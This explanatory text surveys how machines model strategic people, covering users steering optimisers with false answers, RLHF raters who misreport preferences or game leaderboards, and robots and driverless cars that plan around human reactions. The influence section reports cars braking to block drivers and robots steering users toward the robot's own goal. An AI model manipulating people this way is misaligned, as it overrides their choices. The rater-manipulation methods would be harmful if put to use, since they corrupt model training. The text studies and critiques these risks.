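One example shows how a false answer can help. After two truthful answers, a third truthful answer would lead the program to place the highest point near a minor peak. An exaggerated answer makes it search to the left instead, in a region it hasn't yet explored.

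People who could choose their answers scored higher overall than the program did with truthful answers (t(599) = 4.1, p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster (t(596) = 2.2, p = 0.031). Colella and colleagues measured steering from 0, for a true answer, to 100, for the largest deviation the screen allowed. Steering averaged 19.7, with a standard deviation of 26.1, and people who steered moderately seemed to do best. Only two participants did worse than the baseline. One had not understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what the program would do.

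The paper's abstract attributes the gain to users who understand how the optimisation works, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who reported knowing the method well did not score higher overall (t(51) = −0.4), although their scores rose somewhat faster (t(289) = 2.0, p = 0.042). Seeing the program's estimates may have mattered more, since people in a small pilot without that display were much worse at steering.

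A capable user can therefore make up for a naive system if they share a goal and the user can see how the system responds. But most of these participants had a technical background, and few real assistants are as transparent as this program. Steering also left false heights for the curve in the recorded data. Suppose a chemist overrates a molecule so that her assistant will search a neglected family of compounds. She may find a good drug sooner, but a colleague who reuses her ratings will mistake a poor molecule for a promising one. The developer may not notice the problem because the search went well. A system that expected steering might recover the true values from such answers, which is the idea behind the word-guessing study by Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues.

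### People who rate language-model answers

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters pick the better of two answers, and training pushes the language model towards the kind of answer they prefer. The standard model of these choices is Bradley–Terry, which applies the noisy-choice rule, with a precision of 1, to how good the rater finds each answer. Bradley–Terry assumes that raters are sincere, so their choice depends only on the two answers and not on what they want the language model to learn. It is passive in the same sense as the assistant's model of likes.

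Suppose a rater finds A better than B by 0.5 units. If she is sincere, she picks A in 62% of such comparisons. If she wants to push the language model towards answers like A, she may pick A 95% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to her choices then gives a difference of 2.9 units, almost six times the real one. Further comparisons answered the same way will make this wrong estimate more certain.

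Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for combining differing preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

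Strategyproof methods also have a drawback. With k raters, the raters' average benefit under any such method is, in the worst case, at most 1/k of what the best possible model would give them. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either let one particular voter decide or choose between two fixed options.

Under additional assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues can avoid most of this loss by using medians. Suppose three raters want answers of 200, 300 and 700 words. If the developer takes the average, the result is 400, but the third rater can get 700 by claiming to want 1,600. The median is 300 whether the third rater reports 700 or 1,600. Their method takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Its result approaches the best possible model as the numbers of raters and comparisons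 grow.

The median is less suitable when some raters know more than others. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider workers who judge statements, such as reports about traffic, and may misreport to gain influence or pay. They prove that the median never gives full credit to the most accurate worker, so the platform's losses relative to following that worker can grow in proportion to time. Their alternative adjusts each worker's weight once the truth becomes known. They prove that workers then do best by reporting honestly and that the losses grow only with the square root of time. But this method requires a correct answer to check against, and many comparisons of language-model answers have none.

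The way ratings are combined can also give raters an incentive to lie about options they don't care about. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard training implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for every rival that voters rank below it. A rater who wants A to beat B can therefore help A by ranking B below some third option. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated such votes on real comparison data and found they could raise a language model by up to 20 places in a public ranking.

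Whoever decides which rater judges which answer can manipulate the results even when the ratings are honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used recorded judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. They assigned raters to responses based on the raters' past judgments, without changing anyone's workload or the number of raters per response. In one dataset, this raised the share of new responses that a model trained on the judgments flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%, though in another the share rose only from 0% to 5%.

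All of this concerns what strategic people could do, and there is much less evidence that people who rate language-model answers actually behave this way. Hao and Duan cite findings that many online workers falsely claim to have the background or devices required for better-paid tasks, and that weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, but neither of these misreports is a rating of a language-model answer. Treiman and colleagues studied participants who did change their responses because they believed they were training an AI, but their task was to respond to offers of money.

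Inconsistent answers are better documented than strategic ones in actual rating data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled opinion on the questions they answer, or make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that the inconsistencies were systematic and leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

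Filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not remove strategic ones. Someone who always exaggerates in the same direction can look more consistent than a sincere rater who finds two answers nearly equal. The filter could therefore give strategic raters more influence over what the model learns.

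## What goes wrong when a machine plans as if people did not react to it

A machine that correctly infers people's goals can still act badly if it fails to predict how they will react to its actions. Many robots and driverless cars first predict where people will go, then choose the best plan given that prediction. They could instead make a separate prediction for each possible plan, which requires a model of how people respond to each plan.

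Suppose a driverless car could change lanes just ahead of another driver. Merging ahead is worth 10 units to the car if she brakes and −100 if she doesn't, while waiting and merging behind her is worth 4. She has been driving at a steady speed, so the car predicts with 95% probability that she will keep going. That makes merging ahead worth −94.5 on average, and the car waits. But the 95% applies only when nobody is moving into her lane. If she would brake 99% of the time on seeing the car begin to merge, merging ahead is worth 8.9 on average, which is more than the 4 from waiting.

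Planning around people's reactions is also risky, because the machine can predict them wrongly. In this example, merging ahead is the better choice only if the other driver brakes at least 94.5% of the time. A car that overestimates her willingness to brake could hit her, while ignoring her reaction would only waste time.

### A robot in a crowd

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a person could usually walk through.

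One cause is that predictions become less precise further into the future. Suppose ten people share a floor of 20 square metres, and the robot allows for an error of 0.6 metres per second in each person's velocity. After one second, each person could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.1 square metres. After two seconds, each circle covers about 4.5 square metres, and the combined area of the ten circles is more than twice that of the floor.

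*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) proves that even perfect predictions of where each pedestrian will walk would not keep a robot from freezing. If the planner treats those paths as fixed, each additional person leaves less free floor, so the robot's best path gets worse as the crowd grows, until there is no free path left. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor, even if they would let the robot pass. *Frozone* (2020), a later method that steers robots away from places where they are likely to freeze, makes freezing less common but cannot always prevent it without human cooperation.

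Trautman considered assuming that pedestrians always give way. He rejected this because it treats the robot as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. His own model treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with the probability of each path that a person or the robot might take alone, and multiplies these together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair at every moment:

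1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin, and α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.4 if they are h apart, and almost 1 if they are 3h apart. The robot finds the most probable set of paths for everyone at once, takes the first step of its own path, and then recalculates.

The model predicts that a robot and a pedestrian will share a detour because one large sidestep is much less probable than two small ones. Suppose straying x metres from one's usual route has a relative probability of exp(−2x²), and the two need one metre between them to pass. If one of them makes the whole sidestep, the relative probability is 0.14. If each moves half a metre, the combined relative probability is 0.37. If the pedestrian keeps walking straight ahead, the new observations outweigh the prediction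 and the robot goes round her.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months they recorded 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot. The last column of the table shows the results adjusted to the mix of crowd densities that the noncooperative planner faced.

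| Planner's model of pedestrians | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|
| Walk towards one of several goals, whatever the robot does | 63% of 126 | 63% |
| Walk towards a single goal and make room | 28% of 89 | about 42% |
| Walk towards one of several goals and make room | 19% of 108 | about 32% |

The planners in the first and last rows use the same model of each person's route, so they differ mainly in whether they expect cooperation. The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the cooperative one, according to the paper's headline figure. But it also met denser crowds, and adjusting for density reduces the ratio to about two, though there were few runs at the highest densities. Its failures were often collisions with walls, because it crept along the edges of the room to avoid people and could not steer precisely enough.

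A simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and only when it was safe, had no unsafe runs but stopped moving above 0.55 people per square metre. According to the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre.

People can only make room for a robot they notice. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, diners barely saw the first version, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. The operator also stayed within a few metres for safety, which probably affected how people moved.

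In the 2023 scheme, the planner that stopped used a level-0 model, since it only extrapolated people's movement half a second ahead. The noncooperative planner used a level-1 model, in which pedestrians head for places such as the pizza counter. Both failed because the predicted paths did not depend on the robot. The model that fixed this is closest to level 2, since people and the robot adjust to each other, although it doesn't represent pedestrians' beliefs about the robot's goal.

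### Carrying a table together

People and robots in a crowd mostly need to keep apart, but in a joint task they also have to agree on a method, and the person's preferred method may not be the best one. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table through a door. The task goes better if HERB faces the door, because its sensor points forwards, but a partner who doesn't know this may want to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

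The bounded-memory model assumes that the person follows one of two "modes", one for each direction, and remembers only the last k steps. The person works out the robot's mode from these steps, then switches to it with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. The robot does not know α, so it starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. If the person sees the robot's direction and refuses to follow it, the estimated chance that they will switch next time falls from 50% to 25%, and then to 17% after a second refusal. The robot weighs the benefit of the better direction against the time lost in disagreement, and goes along with a person who seems unlikely to switch.

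The length of the memory, k, matters. In a pilot study with 30 people and k = 1, person and robot kept swapping directions in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who repeatedly step to the same side. The robot had just tried the person's original direction when the person went back to it, so the robot's model counted stubbornness as willingness to adapt. The main experiment used k = 3.

The study's 69 online participants controlled their side of the table by clicking buttons and watched the result on video. All of them initially preferred the worse direction. One group worked with a robot that always insisted on the better direction, and another with a robot that used the bounded-memory model. The third group did cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference.

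With the bounded-memory robot, 57% of participants switched to the better direction, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone switched with the insistent robot because there was no other way to finish. But participants trusted that robot less than the bounded-memory one (p = 0.048), and 20% of them commented negatively on its behaviour. Trust in the bounded-memory robot was not meaningfully lower than after cross-training; the researchers had set the largest acceptable drop at half a point on a five-point scale. The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on switching, because the difference in trust between the insistent and bounded-memory robots was barely significant and satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly.

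Cross-training failed to get most people to adopt the better method because it relied on a level-1 model and learned only what they already preferred. In the bounded-memory model, the person recognises that the robot is also following a strategy and may switch to it, which is close to level 2. But the model represents this switch only as a probability, and the person does not consider why the robot prefers its direction or what it will do if they refuse.

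In a follow-up, some participants did anticipate how the robot would react. The 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway, where each side had to choose left or right. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again, while only half of those who had adapted adapted again. Stubbornness alone could explain the 79%, but several people said they held out because they had seen the robot give in and expected it to do so again. One wrote that HERB "would eventually figure it out".

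That participant expected the robot to infer what they wanted from their refusal, which is level-3 reasoning. The bounded-memory model cannot represent this because it treats adaptability as a property of the person, independent of how the robot has behaved before. A robot that gives in when people refuse to adapt may therefore teach them to keep refusing. Nikolaidis and colleagues hypothesise that people adapt less the more they expect the robot to adapt, but leave testing this to future work.

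### Drivers who respond and pedestrians who take advantage

Driverless cars face both problems at higher speeds. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that cars usually predict other drivers' paths and plan to stay out of their way, which makes them defensive and hard to read. Their own car plans with a model of how the driver will respond. Let R_car and R_driver be how good an outcome is for each:

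driver's response to a plan = the action that maximises R_driver, given the plan

car's choice = the plan that maximises R_car, given the driver's response

The researchers estimated R_driver by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. With this model, the car merges ahead of a driver whom it expects to brake, whereas a car that treats her as a moving obstacle merges behind her. The planner also found manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals, such as reversing slightly at a crossing so that the other driver goes first. A user study suggested that such plans do change people's behaviour. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the responsive planner was more efficient than one that treated the person as an obstacle. It could also test a driver's style, for example by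 inching forward to see whether she would let it through.

The model that failed here was level 0, a driver who just continues along a predicted path. A level-1 model is enough to fix this if it takes the car's plan as an input, so level 2 is unnecessary, as it was for the viewer who treats the recommender as a mechanism. But the driver in this level-1 model never acts to change what the car does. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the arrangement as a leader–follower game in which the car is always the leader.

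People can also act first and leave the machine to react. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but a collision is worst for both. Suppose crossing first is worth 1 unit to a pedestrian and being hit is worth −1,000. If 1% of human drivers would fail to stop, stepping out is worth about −9, so she waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only 0.01% of the time, stepping out is worth about 0.9, so she goes. Pedestrians could act "with impunity" because the cars are designed to avoid risk, according to an account of the paper by UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university. This might make neighbourhoods better for walking, but it would slow the cars down in city traffic.

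A model of immediate reactions does not solve this problem. Once a pedestrian has stepped out, stopping is the right choice, and a car that plans each encounter separately will stop every time. But pedestrians also respond to how the car usually behaves, and if it reliably stops, they have a reason to step out. The designer therefore needs a model of people who know how the car tends to behave, whether they treat it as a mechanism or, at level 2, reason from its aim of avoiding collisions. Data from ordinary traffic would be a poor guide because the pedestrians in it were mostly dealing with human drivers.

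Whether people behave this way depends on what they know. According to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball's argument relies on people being able to tell which cars are driverless. *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* found that people under time pressure in a driving simulator were significantly more willing to merge into a given gap ahead of an automated car than ahead of a human driver. By contrast, a pilot study by the British transport research company TRL found that most drivers judged gaps the same way for both, although a few felt more confident pulling out in front of an automated car. TRL attributed the similar judgements to drivers' inexperience with automated vehicles, and expected that some drivers might adapt as the vehicles became common.

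*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, and reliably let in drivers who wanted to get round an obstruction. Bindley told NPR that at a four-way stop they would "always let you go" (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025). They could also remain stuck for minutes behind badly parked vehicles, as electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) reports.

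Waymo has since tried to make the cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. People have also seen them change lanes without signalling, and police stopped one after an illegal U-turn. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure covers all their driving, so it doesn't show how the change in style affected safety.

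These reports fit Millard-Ball's prediction that cautious cars would lose time in city traffic. They are weaker evidence that people deliberately exploited the cars, because a car that always waits will lose its turn even to drivers who don't know it is driverless. Waymo could also have made its cars somewhat more assertive without a better model of people, just by having them accept smaller gaps. However Waymo did it, other road users will probably revise their expectations of the cars.

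### Influence over people

A machine that can predict how people will react to each plan can also choose a plan because of the reaction it will produce. This is a serious objection to better user models. In simulations from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), for example, a car tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car brakes to block them until they change lanes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver.

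Sadigh and colleagues reply that a car affects other drivers whether or not its planner accounts for this. That is true, and a planner that ignores its effects can cause harm by accident, but it doesn't justify every use of knowledge about those effects. A car might brake because the road is blocked, or to force the driver behind out of the lane. Both may affect that driver in the same way, but only the second plan depends on her giving way.

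*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) offers a more practical answer, which is to penalise the car according to how much worse off it leaves the other driver than she could have been. In the merging example, going first gained the car 4.9 units over waiting. If braking leaves the driver 3 units worse off, the car still merges ahead when her loss counts as much as its own gain, but waits when her loss counts twice as much. Adding courtesy also made the model fit human driving significantly better, presumably because people try to be considerate too. However, the paper acknowledges that the right weight is hard to set. Copying human drivers may not be the right way to choose it, since we might not want cars to share their priorities.

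Designers can also measure the effects on people directly. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes judging a car partly by how safe surrounding drivers feel, how aggressive they find the car and how much effort it takes to drive near it. A car that saved time by intimidating people should then score badly, even if nobody crashed.

Robots that assist people need a rule for when to override a person's choice. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm that was clearing a table. Only the arm could move anything, so a robot rewarded purely for performance would ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore added a penalty for visible disagreement, which makes the robot follow users who insist and guide the others towards the goal it rates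 higher. Teams performed better than when the robot simply followed the user's preference, and trust remained high.

This protects people who resist, but it lets the robot steer everyone else, which assumes that the robot's goal is the better one. In another table-carrying experiment with 43 people, those who trusted the robot more at the start and felt less sure of themselves were more likely to adapt to it. If the robot is wrong about the goal, it is most likely to mislead these people.

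## How a higher-level user model is built and used

A system that learns from strategic people needs a likelihood that accounts for what those people expect the system to do next. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) built such a likelihood for a program that searches for the right item by asking yes-or-no questions. They tested it with the word-guessing game mentioned earlier, in which a person has a target word and the program asks whether other words are relevant to it.

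### A program that learns by asking

The program treats the game as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Each pull can win money and provides information about the machine, so the gambler must balance trying unfamiliar machines against playing the one that has paid best so far. In the word game, each word is a machine and a "yes" is a payout.

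Learning about 100 words separately would take far too many questions. The program therefore describes each word k by a list of numbers, x_k, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. A list of weights, θ, represents what the person is looking for. The relevance of a word, written x_k·θ, is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the matching weights. The passive likelihood turns relevance into the probability of a "yes":

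P(yes | word k, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x_k·θ))

A relevance of 0 gives a 50% chance of "yes", and a relevance of 4 gives 98%. Because similar words have similar numbers, an answer about one word also changes the estimates for its neighbours.

After each answer, the program updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule and chooses the next word by Thompson sampling. It draws one θ at random from the updated distribution and asks about the word that would be most relevant if that θ were true. If a word has a 70% probability of being the best choice, the program asks about it 70% of the time. As that probability rises, the program tries other words less often.

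### A user who plans ahead

The passive likelihood contains nothing about the next question. To add it, Peltola and colleagues describe the person's side of the game as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation the agent faces next. It has four parts:

- **States:** the history h of all questions and answers so far, including the current question.
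- **Actions:** "yes" and "no".
- **Transitions:** the probability of each possible next question after each answer, which follows from the program's updating and Thompson sampling.
- **Rewards:** the relevance of each word the program asks about, since the person wants it to reach relevant words quickly.

Let Q(h, y; θ) be the total reward the person can expect from giving answer y now and answering as well as possible afterwards. The noisy-choice rule then gives the probability of each answer:

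P(y | h, θ) = exp(β × Q(h, y; θ)) / [exp(β × Q(h, yes; θ)) + exp(β × Q(h, no; θ))]

If the person looks only one question ahead, the value of an answer is the average relevance of the next word:

Q(h, y; θ) = sum over all words k of P(next word is k | h, y) × (x_k·θ)

This formula doesn't include the relevance of the current word, because the program has already asked about it and no answer can change that. The person compares the words likely to follow a "yes" with those likely to follow a "no", and tends to give whichever answer leads to better words.

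A false answer sometimes serves the user better than a true one. In one of the paper's examples, ten items are arranged in a row, with two peaks in relevance, the higher one on the right. The program's first query is item 6, which lies between the peaks. A user who answers by relevance alone would have only a 6% chance of saying "yes". But the program treats neighbouring items as similar, so a "yes" makes its next query more likely to be near the higher peak. A user who plans ahead therefore says "yes" to item 6 despite its low relevance, much as people exaggerated values to steer Bayesian optimisation.

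Peltola and colleagues note that the user in this model treats the program as part of the environment, so the user needs to know how it reacts but not its goals. Çelikok and colleagues still put the model at L4, the top of their 2019 scheme, because the user plans around a system that adapts. A strict reading of the 2023 definitions would make it a level-1 model with foresight, like the viewer who has noticed that likes bring more of the same. It certainly isn't level 3, because the imagined user expects the program to take every answer literally and doesn't know that the program is looking for a plan.

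### What the program learns from a planned answer

Learning from a planner's answers is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate θ, the program predicts how a planner with that target would have answered. It then raises the probability of the candidates that made the actual answer likely. The planning likelihood replaces the passive one in Bayes' rule, and the rest of the program stays the same.

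Peltola and colleagues use a case with two unrelated items to show how much more a program can then learn from an answer. A planner who prefers item 1 says "yes" to item 1 and "no" to item 2. If the person always gives the best answer, the program can learn which item is better from a single question about either one. A program with the passive model would have to ask about both items several times.

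Suppose a person who answers by relevance alone says "yes" 70% of the time to the better item and 50% of the time to the other (relevances of 0.85 and 0). The program starts with a 50% probability that item 1 is the better one, asks about it, and receives a "yes". With the passive likelihood, that answer raises the probability to 58%, and the program would need about 40 answers on average to reach 97%.

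Now suppose the program expects a planner with a precision of 20, and item 1 is the next question 60% of the time after a "yes" and 40% after a "no". A "yes" then raises the expected relevance of the next question by 0.17 if item 1 is better, and lowers it by the same amount if item 2 is better. The planner would say "yes" 97% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. A single "yes" therefore raises the program's probability that item 1 is better from 50% to 97%.

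This speed is dangerous if the program is wrong about the user. A person who prefers item 1 but answers by relevance alone says "no" to it 30% of the time, and each such answer would make the program 97% sure of the wrong item. Peltola and colleagues therefore combine the two likelihoods in a mixture:

P(y | h, θ, α) = (1 − α) × P_passive(y) + α × P_planning(y)

The weight α measures how much the person plans. The program initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns α together with θ from the person's answers. In the example, the misleading "no" would raise the probability of the wrong item to 82% instead of 97%. Someone who gives different answers about the same item at different times is probably not a precise planner, so the program lowers its estimate of α and treats the answers more cautiously.

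### Results in simulation and with people

To test the model, Peltola and colleagues simulated 100 games. In each, they drew 100 words from a set of 10,000, made one the target and let the program ask 30 questions. Naive users answered by relevance alone, saying "yes" to the target about 98% of the time and to an unrelated word about 2% of the time. Planning users looked one question ahead with a precision of 20.

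| Simulated user | Program expects a naive user | Program expects a planner | Program uses the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Baseline | Much worse than baseline | About the same as baseline |
| Planning | Much better than baseline | Better still | About as good as expecting a planner |

Results improved when the user planned, even if the program took every answer literally, so a wrong user model doesn't always do harm. They improved much further when the program also modelled the planning. Results were worst when a naive user worked with a program that expected a planner. A mixture of the two user models prevented most of that harm and kept most of the benefit of modelling the planning.

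The pattern held with 500 words and with two other datasets, describing wines and leaves. Planning three or four questions ahead helped further. But the results got much worse when the planners' precision was low. In a version of the game with more relevant words, planners gained less from steering the literal program, because honest answers were already more informative.

The simulated planners behave exactly as the program's model says they should, so these results cannot show whether real people do. Ten university students and researchers therefore played the game with a set of 20 words. Each word was the target once with a program that used the passive model and once with a program that used the mixture. Participants answered 15 questions per round without knowing which program they were playing with. Both programs started with the same question and then asked about the word with the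 highest optimistic estimate of relevance, a rule less random than Thompson sampling. Participants could win an extra cinema ticket if the program found the target quickly enough.

The program with the mixture found relevant words faster, and its advantage was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). This is encouraging for a first test, especially because the same people played with both programs. However, the sample of ten people from a university was small and unusual, and the researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

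The study also measured how well the programs searched, not how well their user models fit, so it does not directly test the claim that passive models cannot fit strategic users. The paper does not report how much weight the mixture gave to planning, or which likelihood assigned a higher probability to the participants' answers.

Participants may not have planned, but simply judged relevance in their own way. The researchers calculated the correct relevance of each word from word vectors, which are numbers that a computer derives from how people use words in text. A participant might instead have said "yes" to any word that seemed closer to the target than most. The passive model would misinterpret such answers if it assumes that people say "yes" only to highly relevant words. The planning model might fit them better, because it treats an answer as a comparison between two directions for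 the search. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that their answers will not affect the next question, much as Cen and colleagues varied what people believed about the music player. Only participants who had been planning would then change their answers.

### Questions as evidence of what a system believes

The planning user in this model knows exactly how likely each next question is. Real users rarely know this, but they can learn something from the questions a system has already asked. Keurulainen and colleagues simulate a user who does this on a car-shopping website, which shows two cars and asks which price suits the customer better. The site's user model includes both customers who want cheap used cars and customers who want luxury cars.

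The site tends to choose the pair from which it expects to learn most. The measure is the mutual information I(θ; y | pair, b), which is the average amount by which the answer y will reduce the site's uncertainty about the preferred price θ, given its current belief b. If the site keeps comparing one cheap car with another, it has probably concluded that the customer wants a cheap car and is now working out which one. The simulated customer formalises this reasoning:

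inferred belief = the b that maximises I(θ; y | pair 1, b) + I(θ; y | pair 2, b) + …

The customer looks for the belief that would make all of the site's questions as useful as possible. This is a shortcut, because a full likelihood would also depend on how useful the other possible questions would have been. Without that correction, the customer may be too quick to conclude that the site is unsure about everything, since a very uncertain site could learn from almost any question.

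When the site was 90% sure which group the customer belonged to, five questions were enough for the simulated customer to infer a belief close to the site's actual one. When the site was less sure, the customer could not always infer its exact belief from 20 questions, but could tell roughly which two price ranges the site was undecided between.

Keurulainen and colleagues then gave the site a false belief, a 90% probability that the customer wanted a cheap car when she wanted an expensive one. The customer could teach the site by choosing two cars and saying which was better. A customer who had learned nothing from the questions chose two cars close to her preferred price. A customer who had inferred the site's false belief chose one car at the price the site expected and one at the price she wanted, so her answer directly contradicted that belief.

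To recognise a rhetorical question, Keurulainen and colleagues suggest, a level-5 person could compare two explanations by their ratio:

P(question | the system wants to learn something) / P(question | the system wants to convey something)

Suppose a site would ask a question with an obvious answer 1% of the time if its purpose were to get information, and 20% of the time if its purpose were to show what it believed. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so the question favours showing a belief over getting information by 20 to 1.

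No people took part in this research, so it shows only that such inferences are possible in principle. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest how to look for such inferences in people. Users who choose examples that specifically contradict a system's false belief have probably recognised that belief from the system's questions.

### The general framework and its cost

Both of these models are special cases of a more general idea. An agent that cannot see everything relevant to its choices can keep a probability for each possible state of the world and plan with those probabilities. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends it to a world with other agents.

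They illustrate both versions with a game in which a player chooses between two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs the player 100. Listening costs 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After hearing one growl from the left, the player would still lose 6.5 on average by opening the right door. After a second growl from the left, the player is 97% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right door is worth 6.7 on average.

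If a second player can also open doors, an ordinary POMDP can include this player only as noise, for example as a 20% chance per turn that a door opens. If the tiger is equally likely to end up behind either door whenever this happens, two growls from the left make the first player only 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right door is worth 4.8. The first player also cannot learn anything about the second, such as that the second never opens a door without listening first.

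An interactive POMDP includes a model of the other agent in the state. The player keeps a probability for every combination of world state and model. Some models are "subintentional", such as one in which the other agent picks each action with a fixed probability. Others are "intentional" and include the other agent's own beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may concern the player, including the player's beliefs about the other agent, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit this nesting to a finite depth, because an agent with infinitely nested beliefs can only approximate the best plan.

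Peltola and colleagues describe their program as a shallow case of this framework. It considers two models of the person, a planner and a subintentional user who answers by relevance alone, and α is its belief about which applies. Unlike the tiger problem, this one has no outside world to keep track of, which makes it much easier.

In general, the costs grow quickly in three ways:

- **Size of the belief:** the agent needs a probability for every combination of a state and a model of the other agent.
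- **Horizon:** every further step multiplies the number of possible futures. With three possible actions and two possible growls, a single player in the tiger game has six possible futures after one step, 216 after three and about 60 million after ten.
- **Depth:** to predict another agent, the planner has to solve that agent's planning problem, which may contain further planning problems.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) presents a method that reduces the computation needed to represent beliefs by replacing the full belief with a limited number of samples. But every sampled model of the other agent needs its own samples of what that agent believes. With 100 samples at each level, one level of nesting requires 100 samples, two require 10,000 and three require a million. The method also samples the observations an agent is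 likely to make, which reduces but does not eliminate the extra computation needed to plan further ahead.

A designer can reduce computing time much more by restricting the problem. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes the other agent plans as if it could see the whole situation, which makes its intentions much easier to predict. Prediction time then grows only in proportion to the planning horizon and the depth of reasoning. The assumption works best when the other agent observes its surroundings accurately, so it would suit a driver with a clear view better than a customer who cannot see what a website has inferred about them.

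Peltola and colleagues also had to take a shortcut, because with 100 words, looking four questions ahead means considering 100 million sequences of words for each possible answer. They replaced the possible next words with a single "virtual" word, their weighted average, which left only eight sequences. The program still has to work out the user's best plan again for every θ it considers. For modelling people, the planning horizon is probably a bigger obstacle than the depth of reasoning, since extra levels added little to the fit in laboratory games.

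### Building assistants around a model of the user

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas to assistants in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*. They propose describing any assistive interface as a game between two agents, each with its own observations, actions and rewards. They argue that designers too often treat the user as part of the environment. Doing so assumes that the environment always reacts in the same way, which is false if users change their strategy. It can also lead designers to credit an assistant with results that users achieved by working around its mistakes.

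Finding the best strategies for both agents is usually infeasible, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Gori and colleagues therefore recommend simplifying the game, for instance by having the designer specify how the user behaves. Only the assistant's strategy then remains to be found, and the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. This POMDP includes the designer's model of the user, so the quality of the assistant's strategy depends on that model.

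The two worked examples still use simple users. In one, a person moves a cursor towards a target and sometimes presses the wrong direction. In the other, a language learner either remembers a word or forgets it. Neither person anticipates what the assistant will do. The formalism can represent strategic users, but these examples don't test whether including them improves an assistant.

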